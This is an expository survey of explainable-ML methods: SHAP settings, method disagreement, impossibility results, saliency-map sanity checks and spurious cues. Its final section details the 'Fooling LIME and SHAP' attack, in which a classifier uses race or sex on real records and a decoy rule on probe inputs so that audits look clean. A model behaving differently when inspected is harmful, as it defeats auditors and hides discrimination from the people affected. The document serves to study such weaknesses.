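SHAP takes the difference between a model's output for one person and its average output on a set of background records, and divides it among the inputs. Suppose a model's score is an applicant's income divided by £100,000, and one applicant earns £40,000. If the background is all applicants, whose average income is £30,000, her income gets a SHAP score of +0.10, which is how far she scored above the average applicant. If the background is only approved applicants, whose average income is £55,000, her income gets −0.15, because she scored lower than the average approved applicant.

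Sarpong and Commey report that integrated gradients behaves similarly. Replacing a baseline of zero with the average input can reverse the sign of most features' scores. They consider this a failure only if the analyst does not report the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one. The choice still matters when the analyst has a stake in the result. Hwang and colleagues describe earlier work by Laberge and colleagues, who selected background records to shrink a protected attribute's score while keeping them statistically close to the full data.

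### Features that vary together

Suppose a model's output is its first feature, $f=x_1$. In the data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and both are 0 for half the people and 1 for the other half. For a person at (1, 1), SHAP uses different expected outputs under the marginal and conditional value functions.

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |
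| $x_2=1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the third row. The marginal version fills in $x_1$ from other people's records, whatever $x_2$ is, and gets an average of 0.5. The conditional version uses only people with $x_2=1$, all of whom also have $x_1=1$.

Each feature's SHAP score is the average of what it adds over the two joining orders. In the marginal version, $x_1$ adds 0.5 and $x_2$ adds nothing in either order, so their scores are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so both scores are 0.25.

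Let $x_1$ be home ownership and $x_2$ be race, and let an output of 1 mean approval. The model never uses race, and the marginal score for race is 0. Yet the model approves everyone in one racial group and nobody in the other, a demographic parity gap of 100 percentage points. The conditional score of 0.25 at least indicates that race and the decision are connected.

If $x_1$ is race instead, the model decides by race alone. The marginal version correctly gives race 0.5. The conditional version gives 0.25 each to race and home ownership, even though the model does not use home ownership. The conditional scores are the same in both cases, so an auditor cannot use them to tell a model that uses race from one that uses a stand-in for it. An auditor looking for direct use of race therefore needs the marginal version, and one looking for unequal outcomes would do better to compare approval rates.

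The marginal version also has a weakness, because it runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0). A dishonest developer can exploit such inputs. The model $101x_1-100x_2$ from the heat-map example matches $x_1$ on all real data, but its marginal scores at (1, 1) are 50.5 and −50, while its conditional scores remain 0.25 and 0.25. On less extreme data, conditional scores also depend on how the analyst estimates the links between features. For models made of decision trees, Sarpong and Commey recommend using the marginal version by default and discussing the conditional one when the correlation is built into the data, for example when one column is calculated from another.

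Retraining can also change the ranking. Training on these data could produce $f=x_1$ one time and $f=x_2$ the next, with equal accuracy. A ranking that is faithful to each model must put $x_1$ first for one and $x_2$ first for the other. A ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general theorem that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated.

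### Measuring instability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to measure how much explanations change between similar inputs. Let $E(x)$ be the list of scores for input $x$. Their measure is the largest change in the scores relative to the change in the input, within a small distance $\epsilon$:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

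If two applicants' features differ by 0.05 and their explanation scores are (0.5, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5), the scores differ by 0.5 and the ratio of the two differences is 10. This ratio has no correct value, so it is useful mainly for comparing explanation methods. Tiny changes make little sense when features are categories, as in the COMPAS data, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared real people with similar records.

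In a two-feature example, LIME and SHAP scores were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a neural network. In tests on handwritten digits, added noise barely changed the predicted probability but greatly changed some explanations, with LIME the most sensitive. Overall, methods that alter the input were less stable than those that use gradients, though Ghorbani and colleagues had already shown that gradient methods are also unstable on images.

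Several things affect these figures. LIME draws a new sample for each input, so its scores would differ even if the two inputs were identical. Dividing that difference by a very small distance makes it look large. The figures could also be too low, because the search for the worst nearby input could call LIME or SHAP only 40 times, compared with 200 for the faster methods, and may have missed larger changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when its model is not. They suggest that a developer tracing an error may want to see every erratic influence, while someone trying to understand the subject matter needs the influences that persist across similar cases.

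### When methods disagree

Analysts often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the raw scores from different methods could not be compared directly.

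Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. For a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data with 20 features. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

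For images, methods agreed more when they scored whole regions than when they scored single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored regions, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels. Random sampling explains little of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the scores settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

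Much of the disagreement arises because the methods compute different things. On the tabular datasets, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature, and the second measures how much a feature contributes compared with a baseline. Both can be correct and still rank features differently, even for the simple model $f=2a+b$. At $a=1$ and $b=10$, the gradient is (2, 1), which ranks $a$ first, while gradient times input is (2, 10), which ranks $b$ first.

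An analyst still has to decide which result to report. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in 66.7 percent of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. If a model relies on race where nobody expects it to, an analyst who chooses this way is likely to reject the explanation that reveals it.

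The paper's headline figure is that 86 percent of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements, but it covers only the 14 participants who reported encountering the problem at work. Seven had personal rules, five described no way of resolving it, and two used a further measure such as fidelity. The sample is too small to estimate how common each approach is, although no participant described an established procedure.

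*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable degree of agreement. This spares the analyst a choice but requires retraining, and agreement does not show that the shared explanation is faithful.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often use scores to judge what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a study of cancer trials cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The paper proves that such inferences can fail.

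A simple example is $f(x)=x$, with background data spread evenly from 0 to 1. At $x=0.5$ the output equals the average, so the SHAP score is 0, yet any change in $x$ changes the output. The models $f(x)=1-x$ and $f(x)=0.5$ also have a score of 0 there, so a score of 0 does not show whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same as $x$ increases.

Scores other than zero have the same problem once models can bend. These three models all receive a SHAP score of 0.25 at $x=0.75$.

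| Model | Near $x=0.75$ the output | Output at 0.75 | Average output | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | rises | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then 1 | stays flat | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2-x$ | falls | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The score depends on the model's average output, which depends on how the model behaves far from 0.75. Adjusting the model's behaviour there can produce any score for almost any local behaviour. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues uses the same construction.

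The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output on the background data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it scores each feature from that feature's function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem also has two conditions. The feature must vary continuously around the point in question, and some background values must lie outside the range the user is asking about. The possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple bent line outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size are. Then, for any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling,

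$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the rule's chance of being right when the model has the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its chance of being right when the model has the second, each calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem limits what SHAP can guarantee, but it does not imply that SHAP misleads on every model. For example, someone who knows that a model is a straight line can work out the slope from the score at any point other than the average. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which correctly shows the effect of a small enough change but can fail for a larger one.

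To find out whether trained models behave badly enough for this to matter, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well explanation methods could be used to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, over changes of up to 10 percent of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method worked well on images. The image results are weaker evidence because the tests concerned single pixels, while the SHAP software they used hides groups of pixels at a time.

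They recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature and recording the output. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least 0.01 from a change of up to 0.05. By their formula, $n$ random trials detect such an effect with probability $1-0.6^n$, which is 92 percent after five trials. The number of trials needed rises steeply when features can change together, and they estimate about 20,000 for ten features. Direct testing also requires a precise question and access to the model, which a refused applicant does not have.

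### Stating the settings

Sarpong and Commey defend these methods by arguing that a score has a definite meaning once the analyst states its assumptions. On this view, the marginal score of 0 and the conditional score of 0.25 in the earlier example do not conflict. The first is the contribution of race when the other features keep their values, and the second also includes the information race carries about those features. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and baseline, and have run with enough samples before treating them as conflicting.

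Their 2026 survey proposes a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes such scores:

1. the model and the exact output under explanation;
2. what counts as a feature, including any grouping;
3. the baseline or background data;
4. the value function, or how the method alters inputs;
5. the path or sampling plan;
6. which mathematical properties the method has;
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty;
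8. whether the scores change when the model's weights or the training labels are random;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. known weaknesses that apply to the case.

The second item would have revealed the age bands and the merged race categories, and the fourth would have distinguished the two versions of SHAP. Hwang and colleagues also want audits to cover how developers prepare the data.

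Even a complete checklist would not tell a user which way the output moves, because the three models in the table above share every setting and have the same score. The checklist also does not prevent a lender from trying many settings and documenting only the most convenient one. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the settings in advance or running the method itself.

### Putting a range on each score

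BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, two methods from 2021, address the seventh item by reporting a range for each score. They replace the ordinary regression in LIME or SHAP with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible coefficients. A wide range indicates that the sample is too small or that a straight line fits the model poorly. In the loan example, a range would show that the claim "income is four times as important as debt" is based on a few random draws.

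Such ranges cover only the uncertainty that remains after the analyst has chosen the settings. For $f=x_1$, the marginal score of $x_1$ at (1, 1) has a standard error of 0.05 with 100 random background records and 0.005 with 10,000. As the sample grows, that score approaches 0.5, while the conditional score approaches 0.25. If $x_1$ is race, two analysts could correctly calculate narrow ranges that do not overlap. Analysts could show readers how much the score for race depends on the settings by repeating the analysis under each defensible setting and publishing all the results.

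## Heat maps that miss what an image model relies on

A heat map can look right and still give a false impression of the model. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect the sharpness or contrast of the whole image, so a heat map may have no particular spot to highlight. If such a network's heat maps highlighted the hip joint in X-rays, a doctor could reasonably conclude that it had learned what a fracture looks like and would therefore work in other hospitals.

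The doctor assumes that the map depends on what the network has learned, and that it shows everything the network relies on. Researchers have tested the first assumption by erasing what a network has learned, and the second by training networks to rely on a cue they planted.

### Replacing the trained weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map explains a network, it should change when the network's weights change. They took Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its trained weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output to the input, redrawing the maps at each stage. They also randomised one layer at a time, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

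Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's trained weights were replaced. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, even when no trained weights were left. This method computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also barely changed.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the maps stayed similar to the originals when the sign of each score was ignored. With the signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The weights therefore affected whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, but someone looking at the map would still see a bird.

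In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. These networks had memorised their training images and could only guess on new ones. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. But guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and the digit was easy to see in maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input. An analyst could mistake such a map for one from a network that had learned to recognise digits.

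### Why an outline looks convincing

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles maps from guided backpropagation. People expect a network to recognise a bird by its shape, so they readily accept a map showing that shape as confirmation that the network does.

Even an untrained network can produce outlines. For example, a network might multiply each pixel and its right-hand neighbour by two weights, add the results, set negative totals to zero and sum over the row. The table shows the gradient of this network for three dark pixels followed by three bright ones, with more of the same on either side.

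| Weights | Dark | Dark | Dark | Bright | Bright | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −2, 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are arbitrary, but in each case the gradient changes only around the boundary. Within a uniform area, every pixel has the same surroundings, so the same filter totals are positive and the gradient is constant. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a single layer with a 3-by-3-pixel filter and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

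Methods that multiply the gradient by the input show the object for a simpler reason. Black pixels are coded as 0, so they always score 0. When a digit is on a black background, only the digit can appear in the heat map, even if the gradient is pure noise.

### Objections to the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images may have produced some of these results. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained and an untrained network could both respond to it. Their maps would then look alike even if the explanation method worked perfectly.

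To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of an image than an untrained one. In one task, each image paired a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with a photograph from another, such as a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed the test on images of digits, where the task was to detect whether the bottom half was missing. Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than averages, but the examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. They accept that a map should depend on its model, but they worry that almost any method may pass a well-designed version of the test, which would make passing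 uninformative.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. A common measure of similarity between two maps depends on how their pixels vary together. Maps of random noise do not vary together, so they score very well for changing even though they contain no information about the network. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may explain part of their success on the test.

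Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Areas that strongly activate the lower layers tend to keep their influence. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into another neuron through random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of matching it. A faithful method should therefore produce maps that bear some resemblance to each other before and after randomisation.

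Binder and colleagues also ran a different test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring the highest-scoring patches and recording how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) found the important patches better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This does not settle which method is best, because several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP and blurred patches are unusual inputs. Binder and colleagues consider the randomisation test suitable as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map.

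The two results for guided backpropagation may be compatible. Networks trained on ordinary photographs often depend on the main object, so a map that outlines the object will mark patches that matter. But the map may look much the same when the network depends on something else.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to its own model and reports that randomizing the weights changed the maps considerably. The objections have spread less widely than the original finding. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that gradient-based methods "like Grad-CAM" often behave like edge detectors, although Grad-CAM passed the test in 2018.

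### Networks trained to rely on a planted cue

A map that depends on the network's weights may still fail to reveal a problem. For their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and identify dog breeds. They added a cue to the training images of one class only. For example, every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class included the hospital tag "MGH". The other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

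To test whether a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. They called a network "spurious" if it moved more than 85 percent of these images to the class associated with the cue, and "normal" if it moved fewer than 10 percent for every class and each of the three cues.

They then scored the heat maps on their visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. Identical images score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The table gives average scores for hand X-rays that contain the cue.

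| Cue and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, network relies on it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, network relies on it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. But they also resembled the ideal map when the network ignored the tag, so a user who saw a bright tag could easily reject a sound model. On dog photographs, gradient maps were slightly more similar to the ideal map for normal networks (0.76) than for those that relied on the tag (0.71). Areas that are dark in both maps may account for some of the similarity, but would not explain why the two kinds of network scored so close together.

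Guided backpropagation scored highest for the tag in the first two rows. A tag has sharp edges, so a method that favours edges will tend to highlight it whether or not the network uses it.

For blur, which covers the whole background, the maps bore little resemblance to the ideal. An appendix to the paper gives much higher scores for what appears to be the same comparison, including 0.70 for the gradient, so the exact figures are uncertain. The paper still concludes that every heat-map method performed poorly on blur.

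Someone who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it. On such images, the gradient maps of spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.37, which is weak on the paper's scale. But a user usually has no normal network for comparison, and two normal networks could also produce different maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the tag or the stripes here. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting cues unknown to the user. Even if explanations of normal and defective models differ measurably, it remains unclear whether a person with only one model would notice anything.

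### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanations that do not use heat maps. One, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". The user supplies example images of the concept, and a linear classifier finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from other images. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected reliance on them, and it did not raise false alarms on normal networks. It struggled to detect reliance on blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the six anatomical concepts a radiologist would choose, the scores gave no significant sign of a problem.

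Software can also propose concepts by cutting images into segments, so the user would not have to guess the cue. In these experiments, the segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The other method ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. Given an X-ray with a tag, it returned more tagged training images if the network relied on tags. To detect this, a user would have to choose such an X-ray and then notice what the results had in common. A standard quality measure, the share of top-ranked images from the correct class, improved for networks that relied on a spurious cue, because images with the cue all came from the same class. The measure could therefore give a user more confidence in a worse network.

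### Whether people notice

In the same study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend using a network that identifies dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, though about half of all participants had trained a model. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images, and others saw only the predictions. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious cues.

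Without a warning, people gave the spurious network a median rating of 3 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 if they saw none. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. Some of that caution may have been indiscriminate, since people who saw influential training images also gave the normal network a 3, while those who saw no explanation gave it a 4.

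After being warned that a spurious cue might be present, people shown TCAV scores gave the network that relied on one a median rating of 2, the only clear rejection. People shown SmoothGrad heat maps gave both that network and the sound one a 3, so even with the warning they did not use the maps to tell the two networks apart.

### Cues that heat maps did reveal

Heat maps have also exposed cues that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type based on Fisher vectors, both trained on the 9,963 labelled photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. Both recognised horses well. The LRP maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth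 of the horse pictures had a tag giving the photograph's source.

The researchers also tested the tag's effect by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse" but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The heat map had therefore revealed a cue that had gone unnoticed for years in a collection many researchers used.

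The tag was unusually easy to find because it was visible, stayed in one area and appeared in many of the images that the researchers examined. Inspection of maps for all 20 classes had missed a less obvious flaw in the neural network. Aeroplane photographs usually had plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to use the padding that software added there to make the pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this only after a program sorted the maps into groups with similar patterns. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

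### X-rays from other hospitals

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combined heat maps with a test on new data. They built networks in the same way as recently published systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training data consisted of 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis.

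The networks performed well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The drop revealed a problem but not its cause. Simpler networks did no better, and counting only the Spanish cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not improve the results.

The heat maps suggested an explanation, because they sometimes highlighted the lungs but also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues found that swapping these letters between positive and negative images changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of an image, a position more typical of the positive source, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

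Testing in other hospitals can also miss a classifier's reliance on cues other than signs of disease, because some of those cues exist there too. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even in images from new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 status in both places, a classifier can use it and still pass the external test. The researchers therefore concluded that less than half of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

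Heat maps are least useful for cues that are spread across the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such cues in the data instead. Its "detectives" are networks trained to respond to one property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the data contain a cue that a diagnostic network could learn. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This test can find a cue before anyone trains a diagnostic network, but someone has to think of the cue first, and the test does not show whether a given network uses it.

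### Planted cues in recent tests

Heat maps can work well when the cue is simple. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained to distinguish cars from cats, using pictures in which every car image had a small white square in the top-left corner. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the map fell on it 96 percent of the time for a plain saliency map and 100 percent for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the brightest point fell on the empty corner 56 and 92 percent of the time, respectively. The empty corner probably counted as evidence for "cat", so even these images could reveal that the network relied on the square. The book adds that the tools help "only if you know to check".

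Cues that move around or occur in few images are harder to find than a cue that always appears in the same corner, and someone looking at individual maps could easily miss them. To find such cues, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the scores within recognisable parts of each image, such as sky or text, and compares the totals across many images. On a synthetic version of ImageNet, this revealed cues present in only a small fraction of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that combining maps over a whole data set can assume that a cue stays in one place, and sorts the maps into groups to find several cues at once.

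Some cues are invisible to people wherever they appear in an image, such as the patterns that let networks predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) therefore correlates maps across a data set instead of relying on inspection by eye, but the user must still name the attribute to investigate.

Other methods measure how strongly a network relies on a cue. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that receive both an image and text. Planting a marker in the images raised the average share of the prediction credited to the image from 39.6 to 74.9 percent. The method flags predictions whose shares are unusual compared with a reference set. At one setting, it detected 81 percent of the predictions driven by a planted line of text, with false alarms in 4.4 percent of cases on one data set and 6.7 percent on another. These rates are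 encouraging, but they depend on a reference set that represents normal behaviour.

In *Hide and Seek* (2026), the planted cue appears at four rates. A good method should give real concepts less credit as the network relies on them less. The paper's own method followed this decline on both data sets, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. None of three versions of a rival method did so reliably on both. These tests come from the developers of the methods, who also chose the cues.

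### How far a plausible map should reassure anyone

A heat map's value as evidence depends on how often a defective model would produce a similar map. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a network relies on a spurious cue. The invented rates below show how the map should change that estimate.

| Auditor's situation | Cue bright if network relies on it | Cue bright if it does not | Chance of reliance after a bright cue | Chance of reliance after no bright cue |
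|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the cue | 20% | 5% | 63% | 27% |
| Knows the cue and uses images that contain it | 90% | 40% | 49% | 7% |

In the first row, a map with nothing suspicious lowers the estimate only from 30 to 27 percent, because most defective networks would produce such a map too. A suspicious map is more informative, and the auditor can follow up by removing or adding the cue, as Lapuschkin and DeGrave's teams did. In the second row, a clean map is reassuring only about that one cue. False alarms are frequent, so if the map highlights the cue, someone still has to edit the image to find out whether the network relies on it.

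An auditor who already knows the cue can test whether the model relies on it more clearly by editing images directly than by using a heat map. Heat maps are therefore most useful for suggesting cues nobody has thought of, though they are also least reliable at this. They are most likely to reveal a cue when it is visible and confined to one area, and when the auditor examines many images that contain it. A network that relies on scanner type or image sharpness can repeatedly produce maps centred on the hip joint, and would still fail when the hospital replaces its scanner.

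## A classifier that uses only race and is explained as if it did not

The owner of a biased model may want reassuring explanations if a regulator or customer will examine the model before approving it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decided by race or sex alone, yet LIME and SHAP usually ranked another feature first. Here, the auditor gets the wrong answer even after running a standard explanation method on the biased model itself, whereas in *Fairwashing* the owner explains the model using a misleading surrogate.

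### One rule for people, another for artificial records

LIME and SHAP rely mostly on a model's outputs for inputs unlike the real data. For tables of data, LIME adds random noise to the values in a record, so a count of prior offences can become 2.4 or fall below zero. SHAP mixes values from different people's records. When Slack and colleagues plotted the COMPAS records together with noisy copies like those LIME makes, the two sets covered clearly different areas of the plot.

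A program that can tell the two kinds of record apart lets a model apply a different rule to each:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ comes from the real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased rule, $\psi$ is a harmless rule that ignores race, and $e$ is the combined model that the owner submits for approval. Real people get their decisions from $f$. The explanation mostly reflects $\psi$, because LIME builds each explanation from thousands of altered records and only one real record. It may describe the model's behaviour on the altered records quite well, but no sentencing or loan decisions are based on those records.

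### How often race lost first place

Slack and colleagues used three data sets: ProPublica's COMPAS records, crime figures for 1,994 American communities, and the records of 1,000 German credit applicants. On the COMPAS data, the biased rule labelled every Black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. The biased rule for communities used only their racial make-up, and the one for credit applicants used only their sex. The harmless rules used decoys, features that would not worry an auditor. For defendants and communities, the decoys were one or two columns of invented values unrelated to race. For credit applicants, the decoy was an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

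The researchers then explained the combined models' decisions on a tenth of each data set, which they had held back.

| Data set | Decoys | LIME: decoy took first place | SHAP: race or sex lost first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 | 100% | 84% |
| COMPAS | 2 | nearly all | 67% |
| Communities | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Communities | 2 | nearly all | 71% |
| German credit | 1 | 91% | 85% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0, while the decoy feature's went from 0.0 to 0.42. In a SHAP explanation for a single defendant, race became much less important but did not disappear.

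The models built to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased rule in every held-out case. Those built to fool SHAP matched it in 91 percent of cases on the COMPAS data, 80 percent on the credit data and 75 percent on the communities data. SHAP's artificial records are harder to recognise because each keeps some of a real person's values, so the combined model more often mistakes a real case for an artificial one and applies the harmless rule. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the attacks and measured how well the models distinguished real records from artificial ones. Averaged over the two kinds of record, accuracy was 99 percent for LIME and 71 to 85 percent for SHAP. To hide the bias from SHAP, the owner therefore has to give up some of the biased decisions.

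Changing the settings did not help the auditor much. On the COMPAS data, the attack on LIME worked equally well over a wide range of neighbourhood widths. The attack on SHAP worked equally well whether the background consisted of 5, 10 or 15 typical profiles, and better when it consisted of zeros. Using a second method helped more, because models built against LIME did not work against SHAP, and models built against SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

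### Why SHAP spreads the credit

SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction. The person's record is real, so the biased rule produces her prediction, even though the harmless rule produces almost every other output that SHAP uses. If the two rules give different predictions for her, SHAP has to assign the difference to some of the features.

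An invented model with ten features, including race and a decoy, shows how an explanation can hide the use of race. The decoy is 1 in half of the background records and 0 in the rest. The model applies the biased rule, which uses only race, to the record being explained, and outputs the decoy's value for every other input. For a Black defendant, the rule outputs 1 (high risk). The average output is 0.5, so her feature scores must add up to the difference, 0.5. If her decoy is also 1, it accounts for the whole difference and race gets 0.

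If her decoy is 0, adding it to a partly filled record lowers the output to 0. Adding the last feature then raises the output to 1, because the record is now real. SHAP attributes that increase to whichever feature was added last. Across all possible orders, each feature is last a tenth of the time, so race gets 0.10, as do eight features that the model never uses, and the decoy gets −0.40.

With two decoys, the harmless rule outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither decoy is informative without the other, so the explanation divides the credit between them.

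| Decoys | Harmless rule's output for her | Race | Each decoy | Each other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.10 |

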